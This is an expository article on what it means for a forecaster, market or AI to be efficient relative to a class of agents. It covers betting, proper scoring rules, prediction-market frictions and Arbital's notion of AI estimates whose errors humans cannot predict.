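# Efficiency relative to a class of agents: beliefs that a given set of traders, tests or people cannot beat

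## Bets, scores and predictable errors

A forecaster is efficient relative to a class of agents when no agent in the class can systematically predict the forecaster's errors, within a stated domain and tolerance. The forecaster can be a person, a weather bureau, a market price or a computer program. The class can be a single rival, every investor in a market, every human being, or a set of statistical tests. The best-known version is the efficient market hypothesis in economics, which holds that investors cannot reliably predict how share prices will move. Computer scientists and logicians have developed versions that replace the investors with algorithms.

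A forecaster can be wrong often and by a wide margin and still be efficient relative to a class of agents, as long as nobody in the class can predict the direction of the errors. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an encyclopedia entry on advanced AI, uses the example of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. The AI may not get the number exactly right, but a human should not expect to know in advance that the estimate is 10% too high, because the AI could also use any reasoning that led the human to the error.

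Two old methods can test whether somebody can predict a forecaster's errors. One is to bet against the forecaster, and the other is to score the forecasts once the answers are known. Both methods measure the same thing, and most of the theory relies on this equivalence.

### A probability as a price

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. We can treat this as an offer to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. Anyone who thinks the chance of rain is higher than 60% should buy the ticket, and anyone who thinks it is lower should sell. The question resolves when its answer becomes known and the bets pay out. In this example, it resolves at midnight tomorrow, when a buyer gains 40 cents or loses 60. Below, a trader means any rule that buys or sells such tickets at the forecaster's stated probabilities.

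Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made this reading of probability famous in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out their analysis and its weaknesses. A person may refuse to bet, or may buy a bet only for less than he would sell it for. A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a billionaire. A bet can also affect its own outcome. For example, someone who stakes a fortune on sleeping well tonight may lie awake worrying about the money. One fix is to drop the actual wager and define the probability as the price that the forecaster thinks would favour neither side.

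Play money is also enough to test a forecaster. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, Shafer (2019) proposed testing statistical claims in general by betting against them. The bets can be as small as the bettor likes, since the aim is only to make a point, but the bettor must declare each one before the outcome is known.

The simplest way to profit from a forecaster requires no knowledge of the world. Suppose somebody gives both a statement and its negation a probability of 0.51. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a bookmaker can sell this person a one-dollar ticket on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and somebody can construct one whenever a person's prices break the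 rules of probability. When the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. A coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the rules, is therefore safe from sure losses against traders who know only how the events are logically related. This protection is modest, because a coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong about the weather.

### Scoring a forecast

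Scores arose from a practical dispute among meteorologists. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were tempted to "hedge" by announcing whatever the scoring scheme rewarded instead of what they expected. The remedy was to score each probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast of rain scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it rains and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. This is the usual modern form of the Brier score; Brier's own formula added the squares for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice as large.

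Scoring a forecast by the squared distance between forecast and outcome is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The plain distance is not proper, as an example in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) shows. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance and announces 60% has an expected squared-distance score of 0.24, where lower is better. Announcing 65% instead raises it to 0.2425. Under the plain distance, the same exaggeration lowers the expected score from 0.48 to 0.47, so the forecaster does better by misstating the belief.

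Another proper rule besides the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the long run, every proper rule ranks the true probabilities first. But Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that two imperfect forecasters can swap ranks when the rule changes, even with unlimited data. A claim that one of them is better is therefore incomplete unless it names the rule.

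A forecaster can be calibrated and still be easy to beat. Calibration means that events given probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time, so that it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0. A forecaster who says 50% every day is also calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If the second forecaster trades tickets that pay $1 if it rains at 50 cents each, anyone who has noticed the pattern can buy on odd days and sell on even ones, earning 50 cents per ticket.

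### Why the bet and the score agree

Suppose the forecaster gives the same probability *p* to every case in a group, and an agent picked out the group before any case resolved. In this group the event happens more often than forecast, in a fraction *q* = *p* + *d* of the cases.

Each ticket costs *p* dollars and pays back *q* dollars on average, so buying earns *d* per ticket. (If the event happens less often than stated, the agent sells instead.)

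Now the score. If somebody states a probability *x* for every case in the group, a fraction *q* of the cases score (1 − *x*)² and the rest score *x*². The average is

*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *x*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from the mixture of outcomes inside the group, and no choice of *x* changes it. The term (*q* − *x*)² equals *d*² for the original forecast and zero for the corrected one, so correction lowers the Brier score on these cases by exactly *d*². Conversely, if moving the forecast from *p* up to *q* lowers the score by *d*², the tickets were underpriced by *d*. A predictable error therefore implies both a profitable bet and a possible improvement in the score, and either of those implies the error.

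Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of 200 questions, and a person picks out 50 of them on which the event happens 36 times, or 72% of the time. She buys one ticket on each of the 50, which costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the event happens. She spends $30 and receives $36, a profit of $6, or 12 cents a ticket. The forecaster's Brier score on those 50 questions is 0.2160. Changing 60% to 72% lowers it to 0.2016, an improvement of 0.0144, which is the square of the $0.12 profit per ticket. Averaged over all 200 questions, the improvement is 0.0036.

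That last figure corresponds to a 20% return on the money she spent. It looks negligible in a table of scores because squaring makes small errors look smaller than they do in money.

The forecaster in this example is perfectly calibrated if 120 of the 200 events happen, in which case the rate on the other 150 questions is 56%. The person can win the $6 even if she is the worse forecaster overall. Suppose she says 72% on her 50 questions and carelessly says 40% on the rest. Her Brier score is then about 0.254, which is worse than the forecaster's 0.240, but she can still win the $6. Comparing average scores therefore does not show whether a forecaster is efficient.

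The equivalence does not depend on buying exactly one ticket each time. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, use an identity that covers varying stakes. Let a trader buy *s* tickets on a question, where *s* lies between −1 and 1 and a negative number means selling. Write *y* for the outcome. The trader's profit is *s*(*y* − *p*). If the forecaster had moved the forecast by *s*, the squared error would have been

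(*y* − *p* − *s*)² = (*y* − *p*)² − 2*s*(*y* − *p*) + *s*².

So the improvement in the score is twice the trader's profit, less the square of the stake. Any adjustment that improves the average score by *g* therefore gives a betting rule that earns at least *g*/2 per question on average. Conversely, if a trader earns *b* per question on average, the forecaster can improve the average score by at least *b*² by moving each forecast by *b* times that trader's stake. Błasiok and colleagues prove their theorem for traders who see only the forecast and vary their stakes gradually with it, but the algebra holds whatever the trader knows.

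Dutch books fit the same pattern. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, describe de Finetti's two tests of coherence. No set of bets at the stated prices may lose for certain, and no rival set of forecasts may have a better Brier score for certain. In the example with 0.51 on each side, each ticket is overpriced by one cent, so buying both loses two cents for certain. Lowering both probabilities to 0.50 improves the summed Brier score by 0.0002, or twice the square of 0.01, whatever the outcome. Predd and colleagues prove more generally, for every proper scoring rule, that for each incoherent forecast some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome, and that no rival does so against a coherent forecast.

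The logarithmic score is linked to betting through the growth of wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, model equally patient traders with logarithmic utility. Each outcome multiplies the ratio of two traders' wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If one trader gave an event a probability of 72% and the other 60%, the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not. The logarithm of each factor is the difference between the traders' logarithmic scores for that outcome. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, put this connection to practical use in a market scoring rule, which works as a scoring rule for one person and as a betting market for many.

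### Foresight, hindsight and luck

Everything above assumes that the agent chose the cases before they resolved. Anyone can go through 200 settled questions and pick out 50 on which the event happened, but this shows nothing about the forecaster.

Lasting miscalibration is a predictable error, because anyone who keeps records can correct it without hindsight. If it rained on only 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, changing those forecasts to 40% would lower the Brier score on those days by 0.09, but the 40% figure is known only at the end. Foster and Hart show that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast achieves the full reduction in the long run, however the weather behaves.

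Luck is harder to rule out. If 60% had been the right probability for all 50 of the person's questions, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 36 or more of the events happening. Shafer measures the strength of the evidence as the factor by which a bettor multiplies the money at risk. Suppose she bets 30% of her current money on each of the 50 events in turn, at the odds a 60% probability implies. Each win multiplies her money by 1.2 and each loss by 0.7, so after 36 wins and 14 losses she has about 4.8 times her starting money. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive. If she won at the same rate over 200 such questions, her factor would exceed 500. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) stresses that she can change her method along the way, provided that she makes each bet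 before seeing the outcome and risks only the money her earlier bets have left her.

### What a claim of efficiency has to specify

Arbital's definition of efficiency has two qualifications, "relative to you" and "within a domain". A testable claim needs a few more, and would take this form: no agent of a given type, with given information and computing power, can earn more than x cents per ticket by betting at the forecaster's prices on a given set of questions over a given period.

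How each blank is filled can change whether the same forecaster counts as efficient. The person who beat the 60% forecasts may have read local newspapers that the forecaster never saw, and without them she would have no edge. Computing power matters even when everybody has the same facts. If a bet that the trillionth digit of pi is even sells for 50 cents, people with pencils cannot beat that price, but anyone with a big enough computer can. The choice of questions matters because her edge may cover town elections but not exchange rates. Tolerance matters because an error of 12 cents refutes a claim of efficiency to within one cent but not to within 15. Some tolerance is usually reasonable, since real traders also pay to trade. The period matters because somebody may find a gap in March that the forecaster has learned to close by June, though 50 questions are too few to establish that there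 was a gap.

How much of a forecaster's score counts as correctable error depends most of all on the class of agents. Someone may sort the forecaster's cases more finely than the forecaster did, like the person who separated 50 questions from the other 150. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that, under every proper scoring rule, the forecaster's score then splits into two parts. Correct labels on the finer groups would remove the first part, and the second comes from the mixture of outcomes left inside each group. Sorting more finely can only move score from the second part to the first. If every case has its own group, no mixture remains and the whole score counts as correctable error.

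An agent who sorts that finely already knows every answer. For any sequence of outcomes, the set of all conceivable agents includes one like this, even if only a trader whose arbitrary list of purchases and sales happens to be right throughout. If 120 of 200 forecasts of 60% come true, this trader gains 40 cents on each of 120 tickets bought and 60 cents on each of 80 sold, $96 in all. The trader gains just as much if the events were tosses of a biased coin and 60% was the best possible forecast. A forecaster is safe from every conceivable agent only by announcing 0% or 100% every time and never being wrong.

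## Market efficiency, information and the cost of trading

In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama defined an efficient market as one whose prices "fully reflect" the available information. He distinguished three forms of efficiency according to which information prices reflect. In the weak form, nobody can profit from studying past prices. In the semi-strong form, nobody can profit from any public information, such as company accounts or news reports. In the strong form, nobody can profit even from private information, so a director who knows of a coming takeover gains nothing by buying shares early. Fama already had evidence against the strong form, since company insiders and the dealers who kept the New York Stock Exchange's order books did profit from information only they had.

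Each form picks out a class of traders by what they know. Michael Jensen added costs in 1978. He defined a market as efficient with respect to some information if nobody can make an economic profit by trading on it, meaning a profit after all costs and fair pay for the risk. The person in the previous section won $6 from 50 of the forecaster's questions. If finding those questions took two hours in which she could have earned $30, she made an economic loss, and the forecaster was efficient relative to her in Jensen's sense. If she could have bought a thousand times as many tickets at the same prices, she would have earned $6,000 for the same two hours. So a claim of efficiency also depends on how much the class can trade.

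*Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (Timmermann and Granger 2002, published in a journal in 2004) defines a market as efficient if traders cannot profit by using the forecasting models and search methods available at the time to choose and apply a forecast. If somebody with a modern computer finds a pattern in the share prices of 1965 that nobody could have found then, it does not show that the 1965 market was inefficient. Timmermann and Granger also point out that stable patterns disappear once investors discover them, because trading on a pattern moves the price. A pattern in old data may therefore be gone by the time anyone bets on it.

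### A band of prices that nobody corrects

Let *q* be the best estimate that any member of the class could form, and let *c* be the cost per ticket of trading on it. While the price stays within *c* of *q*, no member gains by trading, so none pushes the price closer to *q*. The market is then efficient relative to the class, with a tolerance of *c*.

An example shows how large *c* can be. On Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, people trade such tickets with one another for real money. Kalshi charges a fee per ticket of 7 cents times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the price in dollars. The fee is 1.75 cents for a 50-cent ticket and, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), 1.2 or 1.3 cents on an average trade. Suppose the event is a year away, the class's best estimate is 60%, and the bid-ask spread is two cents, so that buyers pay one cent more than the quoted price and sellers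 receive one cent less. A trader who thinks the price is too high buys a No ticket, which pays $1 if the event does not happen. Either ticket locks up the trader's money until resolution, and we assume that the money could have earned 5% elsewhere.

| Quoted price | Trade | Ticket | Fee | Lost interest | Total cost | Expected payout | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54¢ | Buy Yes | 55¢ | 1.73¢ | 2.84¢ | 59.57¢ | 60¢ | +0.43¢ |
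| 55¢ | Buy Yes | 56¢ | 1.72¢ | 2.89¢ | 60.61¢ | 60¢ | −0.61¢ |
| 64¢ | Buy No | 37¢ | 1.63¢ | 1.93¢ | 40.56¢ | 40¢ | −0.56¢ |
| 65¢ | Buy No | 36¢ | 1.61¢ | 1.88¢ | 39.49¢ | 40¢ | +0.51¢ |

The price can therefore stay anywhere from 55 to 64 cents, and nobody who knows that the right figure is 60 will correct it. The range extends slightly further below 60 than above it because, at these prices, buying Yes tickets ties up more money than buying No tickets. If the exchange paid 5% interest on locked money, the range would shrink to 58–62 cents.

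If an event's true probability is 60% and the market price is 55 cents, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected Brier score 0.0025 better than the market's, but can't profit from the difference after trading costs. Anyone who uses market prices as a benchmark for AI forecasts has to allow for this.

Long waits for a payout visibly affect real prices. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, which traded on Polymarket, a large blockchain-based prediction market. For months the No ticket traded at around 96 cents. A buyer at that price stood to earn only about 4.2%, after locking up the money for most of a year, so the price did not necessarily mean that traders gave the Second Coming a 4% chance.

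Fees can also eliminate a real edge. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), which tests trading strategies on Polymarket, finds that for one version a 1% fee left the median return negative, although the mean was still positive. Large orders cost even more, because only a few tickets may be on sale at the quoted price. Patient traders have a narrower band, because they can post an offer and wait for somebody to accept it, earning the spread instead of paying it.

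### Why some error must remain

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot contain all the information people could gather if gathering it costs something. Suppose it costs $1,000 to research an election properly, and a trader can buy 20,000 tickets before the price moves. The trader then has to gain an average of 5 cents per ticket from the research just to cover its cost.

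The price cannot already reflect everything the research would reveal. If it did, a trader who paid $1,000 for the research would trade no better than one who simply read the price, so nobody would pay for it, and no trades would carry the results into the price. The market also cannot settle into a state where nobody does research, because a single trader who did it could buy at an uninformed price and profit. It settles somewhere in between, when one more researcher would earn just enough to cover the $1,000. With 20,000 tickets, that requires an average gap of five cents between the price and what research would show.

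Grossman and Stiglitz also had to assume some random buying and selling, which hides the informed trades. If only informed people traded, everyone else could work out what they knew from the way the price moved.

Their model gives an exact measure of how much stays out of the price. Let *V*<sub>price</sub> be the variance of the asset's value for someone who sees only the price, and *V*<sub>research</sub> the variance for someone who has done the research. Let *k* be the cost of research and *a* the traders' aversion to risk. When some traders do research and others do not, and ignoring interest,

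*V*<sub>price</sub> / *V*<sub>research</sub> = e<sup>2*ak*</sup>.

If research is free, the ratio is 1 and the price is as informative as research. At any positive cost, the ratio is above 1 and people who only read the price remain less well informed than those who do the research.

In the April 2026 paper *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung used Polymarket's public trading records to look for informed traders. According to The Jerusalem Post, they analysed 1.72 million accounts and about $13.76 billion of trades on 98,906 events from 2023 to 2025. LeCompte, who reviews investment research, explains that they compared the direction of each account's trades with random directions, and counted a winning account as skilled if chance could not explain its gains. About 3.1% of accounts qualified. Together,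 these accounts and the market makers (the 0.1% of accounts that mainly post offers for others to accept) took more than 30% of the profits. When the researchers checked the skilled accounts on data not used to select them, 44% still counted as skilled.

Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, adds that the skilled accounts' trades predict final outcomes and make prices more accurate, and that these accounts' profits come from the losses of the majority. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz well. Polymarket's prices are not efficient relative to the best 3% of its users, and those users' profits are their payment for information. Trading records do not show what traders spent on research, so we cannot tell whether the skilled ones make an economic profit in Jensen's sense.

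A large profit is weak evidence of skill. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts in the study it covers showed skill. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits, mostly by posting offers and waiting for others to accept them. Users who did well one month had a modest tendency to do well the next, but Akey and colleagues warn that this may reflect which accounts stayed in the sample.

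### Mispricing or a wrong model of returns

Any test of whether a market is efficient is also a test of some model of risk, because the tester must first say what returns an efficient market would produce. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Suppose shares in small companies return 12% a year and shares in large ones 8%. Investors may be underpricing small companies, or the extra 4 percentage points may be fair compensation for a greater risk of failure in a recession. The return figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, a Reserve Bank of Australia survey (2000), calls this the "bad model" problem and maintains that researchers can still draw important conclusions about efficiency.

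Prediction markets suffer less from it. Each question gets a definite answer, so one can compare prices directly with how often the events happen. But a few tickets work as insurance. People might knowingly pay 25 cents for a ticket on a recession that they think has a 22% chance of happening, because it pays out when they are likely to need the money.

A more common difficulty is that traders have to wait to be paid. On Polymarket, Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain tickets looked more underpriced the longer they had to run, by about 1.7 cents for every extra hundred days. They model the price as the probability multiplied by a discount for waiting, whereas a researcher who treats prices as probabilities would call the underpricing a forecasting error. They estimated the discount from the highest prices at each length of time before resolution, using only tickets that had stayed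 at 90 cents or more for at least a week and had not later collapsed. The implied returns averaged between 3% and 7% a year, depending on the cutoff they used. Allowing for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of the effect of time. The larger figure is probably too high, since their method counts any remaining doubt about the outcome as part of the discount for waiting.

How researchers group bets can matter as much as which model they use. Bettors have long overpaid for longshots, which are bets on unlikely events. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for this pattern in the same Polymarket trades that Akey and colleagues used. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, although the confidence interval includes zero. Purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents per dollar. Longshot buyers lost 6.3% when each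 market counted equally, but gained 4.1% when the researchers pooled related markets, such as those for all the candidates in one election, and counted each event equally.

Even the largest of these losses would leave little profit for someone taking the other side. If a 5-cent ticket loses 19.3% on average, it is worth about 4 cents. A trader who bets against it buys a No ticket for 95 cents and expects to gain about 1 cent, before any fee. When the bet takes a few months to resolve, the error is too small for anyone to correct.

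### Errors that traders can see but not correct

In 1997 Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that professionals may not trade against a pricing error they know about, because they mostly trade with other people's money. If a trader buys an underpriced asset and its price falls further, the trader shows a loss, clients withdraw their money, and the trader has to sell just when the asset has become a better bargain.

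Polymarket's rules make it much easier to correct prices when a full set of No tickets is underpriced than when a full set of Yes tickets is. In an election with three candidates, exactly one Yes ticket will pay, so a full set of Yes tickets is worth $1 at resolution and a full set of No tickets is worth $2. A trader who buys the No set for $1.97 can exchange it for $2 at once through the platform's converter. A trader who buys the Yes set for 97 cents is just as certain to gain 3 cents, but has to wait for the election because there is no converter for Yes tickets.

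Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, replayed order books from sampled hours in April and May 2026. They counted 2,098 episodes in which Yes tickets were too cheap relative to No tickets, after fees, and only 36 in which No tickets were too cheap. Of the 624 episodes whose length they studied, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Both kinds of ticket concern the same events, so differences in what traders know can hardly explain why one kind was underpriced so much more often. Consistent with this, traders who used the converter made about $1.09 million, while those who bought full sets and waited made $32,000. Competition seems to have reduced even the profits from the converter, from a median of about $1 per conversion in mid-2024 to 8 cents by early 2026.

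Prices for the same bet also differ between exchanges. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched more than 100,000 events across ten platforms and found average differences of 2–4% on equivalent bets. A trader who buys Yes on one platform and No on another cannot cancel one against the other, so money stays locked up on both until resolution. Traders also cannot easily be sure that two bets are the same. Kalshi's market on New York City's highest temperature uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses LaGuardia Airport, so a trader who buys Yes on one and No on the other can lose both bets.

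Traders cannot profit from correcting an error that is not in a market price. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2017) gives an example in *Inadequate Equilibria*. Yudkowsky and several economists thought the Bank of Japan was holding back the economy by creating too little money. Investors who agreed could not profit by selling Japanese shares, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. Only the bank's governors could change the policy, and they earned no bonus for getting it right. Share prices can therefore be efficient even when the policy that depresses them is plainly mistaken, and an outsider may be right about the policy without being able to beat the market.

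### Outside forecasts and AI traders

One way to test a price is to see whether a particular model can beat it. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) describes how a researcher named Young fed 43 measurements of recent trading into a statistical model of Polymarket's 15-minute bets on the price of Bitcoin. The model forecast slightly worse than the market price, and simulated trades based on its forecasts lost a little money. This is evidence that the market for those bets is efficient relative to models of that kind.

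In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) tested Kalshi's prices against poll-based election forecasts. In the month before the 2024 American presidential election, Kalshi and three other betting markets had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 on the national race, while three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252 (lower is better). A trader who used any of the models to bet against Kalshi would have lost money in every group of presidential contests. PredictIt, another exchange, scored 0.219. It allows each trader only $850 per contract, so a trader who saw an error could bet only that much to correct it.

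These results are weaker than they look. Donald Trump won the election and all seven battleground states, so any forecaster who had leaned further towards Trump would have scored better, and a month of daily scores on one race still depends on a single outcome. By contrast, in 24 House of Representatives races that together drew less than $250,000 of trading, the model from the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 and Kalshi 0.241, and betting with the model would have made money. Only about $10,000 was at stake per district, so few professionals would have found these markets worth their time.

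A market can also beat the experts and still make predictable errors. Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues studied bets on company earnings and found that the expectations implied by prices were more accurate and less biased than those of Wall Street analysts. But prices overreacted in the short term, so a trader who knows this can in principle bet on the reversal.

AI has recently changed who can trade and at what cost. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a startup founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is a factor of about 57,000, far above the 1,000 that Shafer suggested might be conclusive. But Shafer's measure applies to a bettor chosen in advance, and we heard about this one because it won. At fair odds, each bettor has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money that much,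 so we should expect no more than two such winners among 100,000 bettors. Luck is therefore an unlikely but not absurd explanation, and the story rests on the founder's word.

In the essay, AI traders can make money without forecasting better than the best people. A human may need several hours to find a mispriced market and work out a bet, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets every week. Prices can therefore be efficient relative to human traders, given what their time costs, without being efficient relative to traders whose time costs almost nothing. The founder said the AI could not repeat its success because it had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar AIs had begun to compete, as we would expect from Timmermann and Granger's account.

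### From prices to beliefs

The cost band also applies to beliefs that nobody trades, because finding an error takes time, data or computing power. Suppose a person holds 200 beliefs and can check each one for $1. One in twenty is wrong, and correcting an error is worth $12 to her. Checking them all would cost $200 and gain her $120, so she reasonably leaves all ten errors in place. In hindsight, she could have corrected them for $10, but she did not know which ten to check.

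A reasoner with limited resources can therefore be efficient only up to the cost of finding her own errors. This tolerance shrinks when more depends on the beliefs. If each correction were worth $30, the same search would gain her $300 and she should make it. The tolerance also shrinks when checking costs less, and it can differ between her and a rival. A rival who can check each belief for 10 cents would spend $20 on the whole search, and could profitably look for errors that she was right to ignore.

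A trader who finds an error in a market price moves the price by betting on it, whether or not anybody else agrees. Private beliefs lack this advantage, because someone who finds an error in another person's beliefs can change them only if that person listens.

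## An AI whose errors humans cannot predict

Yudkowsky applied the economists' idea of an efficient price to the beliefs of a single agent. In Arbital's definition, an agent is epistemically efficient relative to a person, within a domain, if she cannot predict a directional bias in its estimates. She cannot pick out in advance any kind of question in that domain on which she would have reason to move the agent's estimate up or down.

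She has to expect the AI's errors to average zero, but she may still know a good deal about them. She may know that its count of the hydrogen atoms in a star is probably off by about 5%, because nobody can measure a star's mass exactly. She may even know that the count is more likely to be too low than too high, as long as the rarer overestimates are large enough to balance the more common underestimates.

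Rare, large errors also explain one of Arbital's stock-market examples, in which someone makes steady money by selling options with a simple strategy. Selling an option is like selling insurance, since the seller collects a small premium and occasionally pays a large claim. Suppose the premium is $1 a month, with a 1% chance each month of having to pay $100. The seller gains nothing on average, but has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 months without a claim and showing a $50 profit. The entry recommends being suspicious of such records, and of anyone who expects to predict 10% monthly moves in the share prices of large American companies. It argues that we should be at least as suspicious of a person who proposes to improve on an efficient agent's estimates.

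If a neighbour's rain forecast is closer than the AI's on one day, that does not refute the AI's efficiency unless she can tell beforehand on which days her forecast will be better.

### Estimates and strategies

Yudkowsky pairs this notion with one about actions. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a person if its strategy achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy she can think of. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* illustrates this with chess programs. A program from 1985 might lose to a fairly strong amateur, who could notice that it moved its queen too often. By 2015 an ordinary player could no longer detect such habits. If a 2015 program makes a move that looks bad to her, she should conclude that the move is better than she thought, or that the one she expected is worse.

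The metaphor in the title is a time machine that looks ahead to the result of every possible output and always gives the one that leads to the most paperclips. It is meant to stop people from imagining that they could talk a paperclip-making AI into preferring something else. But it overstates the AI's abilities. The time machine could immediately produce the key to a 4096-bit cipher, whereas an AI can be efficient relative to humans without finding the key, since no human can find it either.

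An agent can be efficient in one sense and not the other. A chess program that understated its chance of winning by a tenth in every position would still rank the moves correctly and play just as well, but anyone with its records could correct its estimates. Share prices, by contrast, may be epistemically efficient, but they do not choose anything. Arbital points out that nobody knows how to spend $100 million to get a market to design a thorium nuclear plant at least as good as any a human could propose.

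Efficiency also differs from superhuman ability. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, calls a machine superintelligent if, in every cognitive domain, it is either far better than all humans or as good as possible. (The second option covers games like tic-tac-toe, where perfect play only guarantees a draw.) A program can be far better than all humans at chess and still occasionally make a move that a grandmaster can see is a mistake. Arbital described the chess programs of its day this way, as efficient relative to an ordinary player but not relative to humanity.

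An agent can be unpredictable without being efficient. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, compares IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, a person assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that surprises her is probably good if Deep Blue made it and probably a blunder if RandomBlue did. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that an AI could be unpredictable merely because it searches among options that humans handle badly, and still be less competent than a human overall.

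### One person, every person, and everyone together

"Efficient relative to humans" can mean at least three things. Here, *p* is the AI's probability, *Y* is the outcome (0 or 1), and *I*<sub>1</sub>, …, *I*<sub>n</sub> are what each of *n* people knows. E[*Y* | …] is the best forecast of *Y* given the information after the bar.

- **Relative to one person:** E[*Y* | *p*, *I*<sub>1</sub>] = *p*.
- **Relative to every person singly:** E[*Y* | *p*, *I*<sub>i</sub>] = *p* for each person *i*.
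- **Relative to everyone together:** E[*Y* | *p*, *I*<sub>1</sub>, …, *I*<sub>n</sub>] = *p*.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it. An AI's forecasts of a hospital's staff shortages may be efficient relative to a passer-by but not relative to the head nurse. The gap between each person alone and everyone together is less obvious, but it can be wide. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a standard example, in which Alice and Bob each see the result of a private coin toss and the question is whether the two results differ.

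Suppose an AI that has seen neither Alice's coin nor Bob's gives a 50% chance that they match. Alice sees that hers is heads, but Bob's is equally likely to match it or not, so her best forecast is also 50%, and so is Bob's. Neither can expect to profit by betting against the AI, however many times they repeat the game. If they show each other their coins, they know whether the coins match and can earn 50 cents on every $1 ticket.

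The problem arises because neither coin helps alone, but the two together determine the answer. Frongillo and colleagues call such pieces of information complements. Clues are substitutes when each improves the forecast less for someone who already has the other. If neither clue alone improves on the AI's forecast, and neither helps more when added to the other, then the two together cannot improve on it either. Their theorem extends this to two ideal reasoners who nearly agree. If the reasoners' clues are substitutes, and remain so however much the two have already disclosed, then their estimates are also close to the one they would reach by sharing everything. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) proves a similar result for clues that are independent once we know the outcome. The coins fail this condition, because once we know that they differ, seeing one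 reveals the other.

Small tolerances can also add up when many people pool ordinary clues. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 50% on each of many questions, and each of 100 people has a clue that points to the right answer 52% of the time, independently of the others. One person can gain 2 cents per ticket, which trading costs would probably cancel. The majority of the 100 clues is right about 65% of the time, and betting with it gains about 15 cents. The AI is then efficient to within 2 cents relative to each person, but not relative to the group.

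A claim that an AI is efficient relative to humanity also has to specify whether people exchange their evidence or only their estimates. Frongillo and colleagues cite a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who showed that two ideal reasoners can come close to agreement by taking turns stating their current estimates. The number of messages depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much they know. But Alice and Bob both start at 50%, so they agree from the beginning and never learn the answer by exchanging estimates.

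### From capability to efficiency

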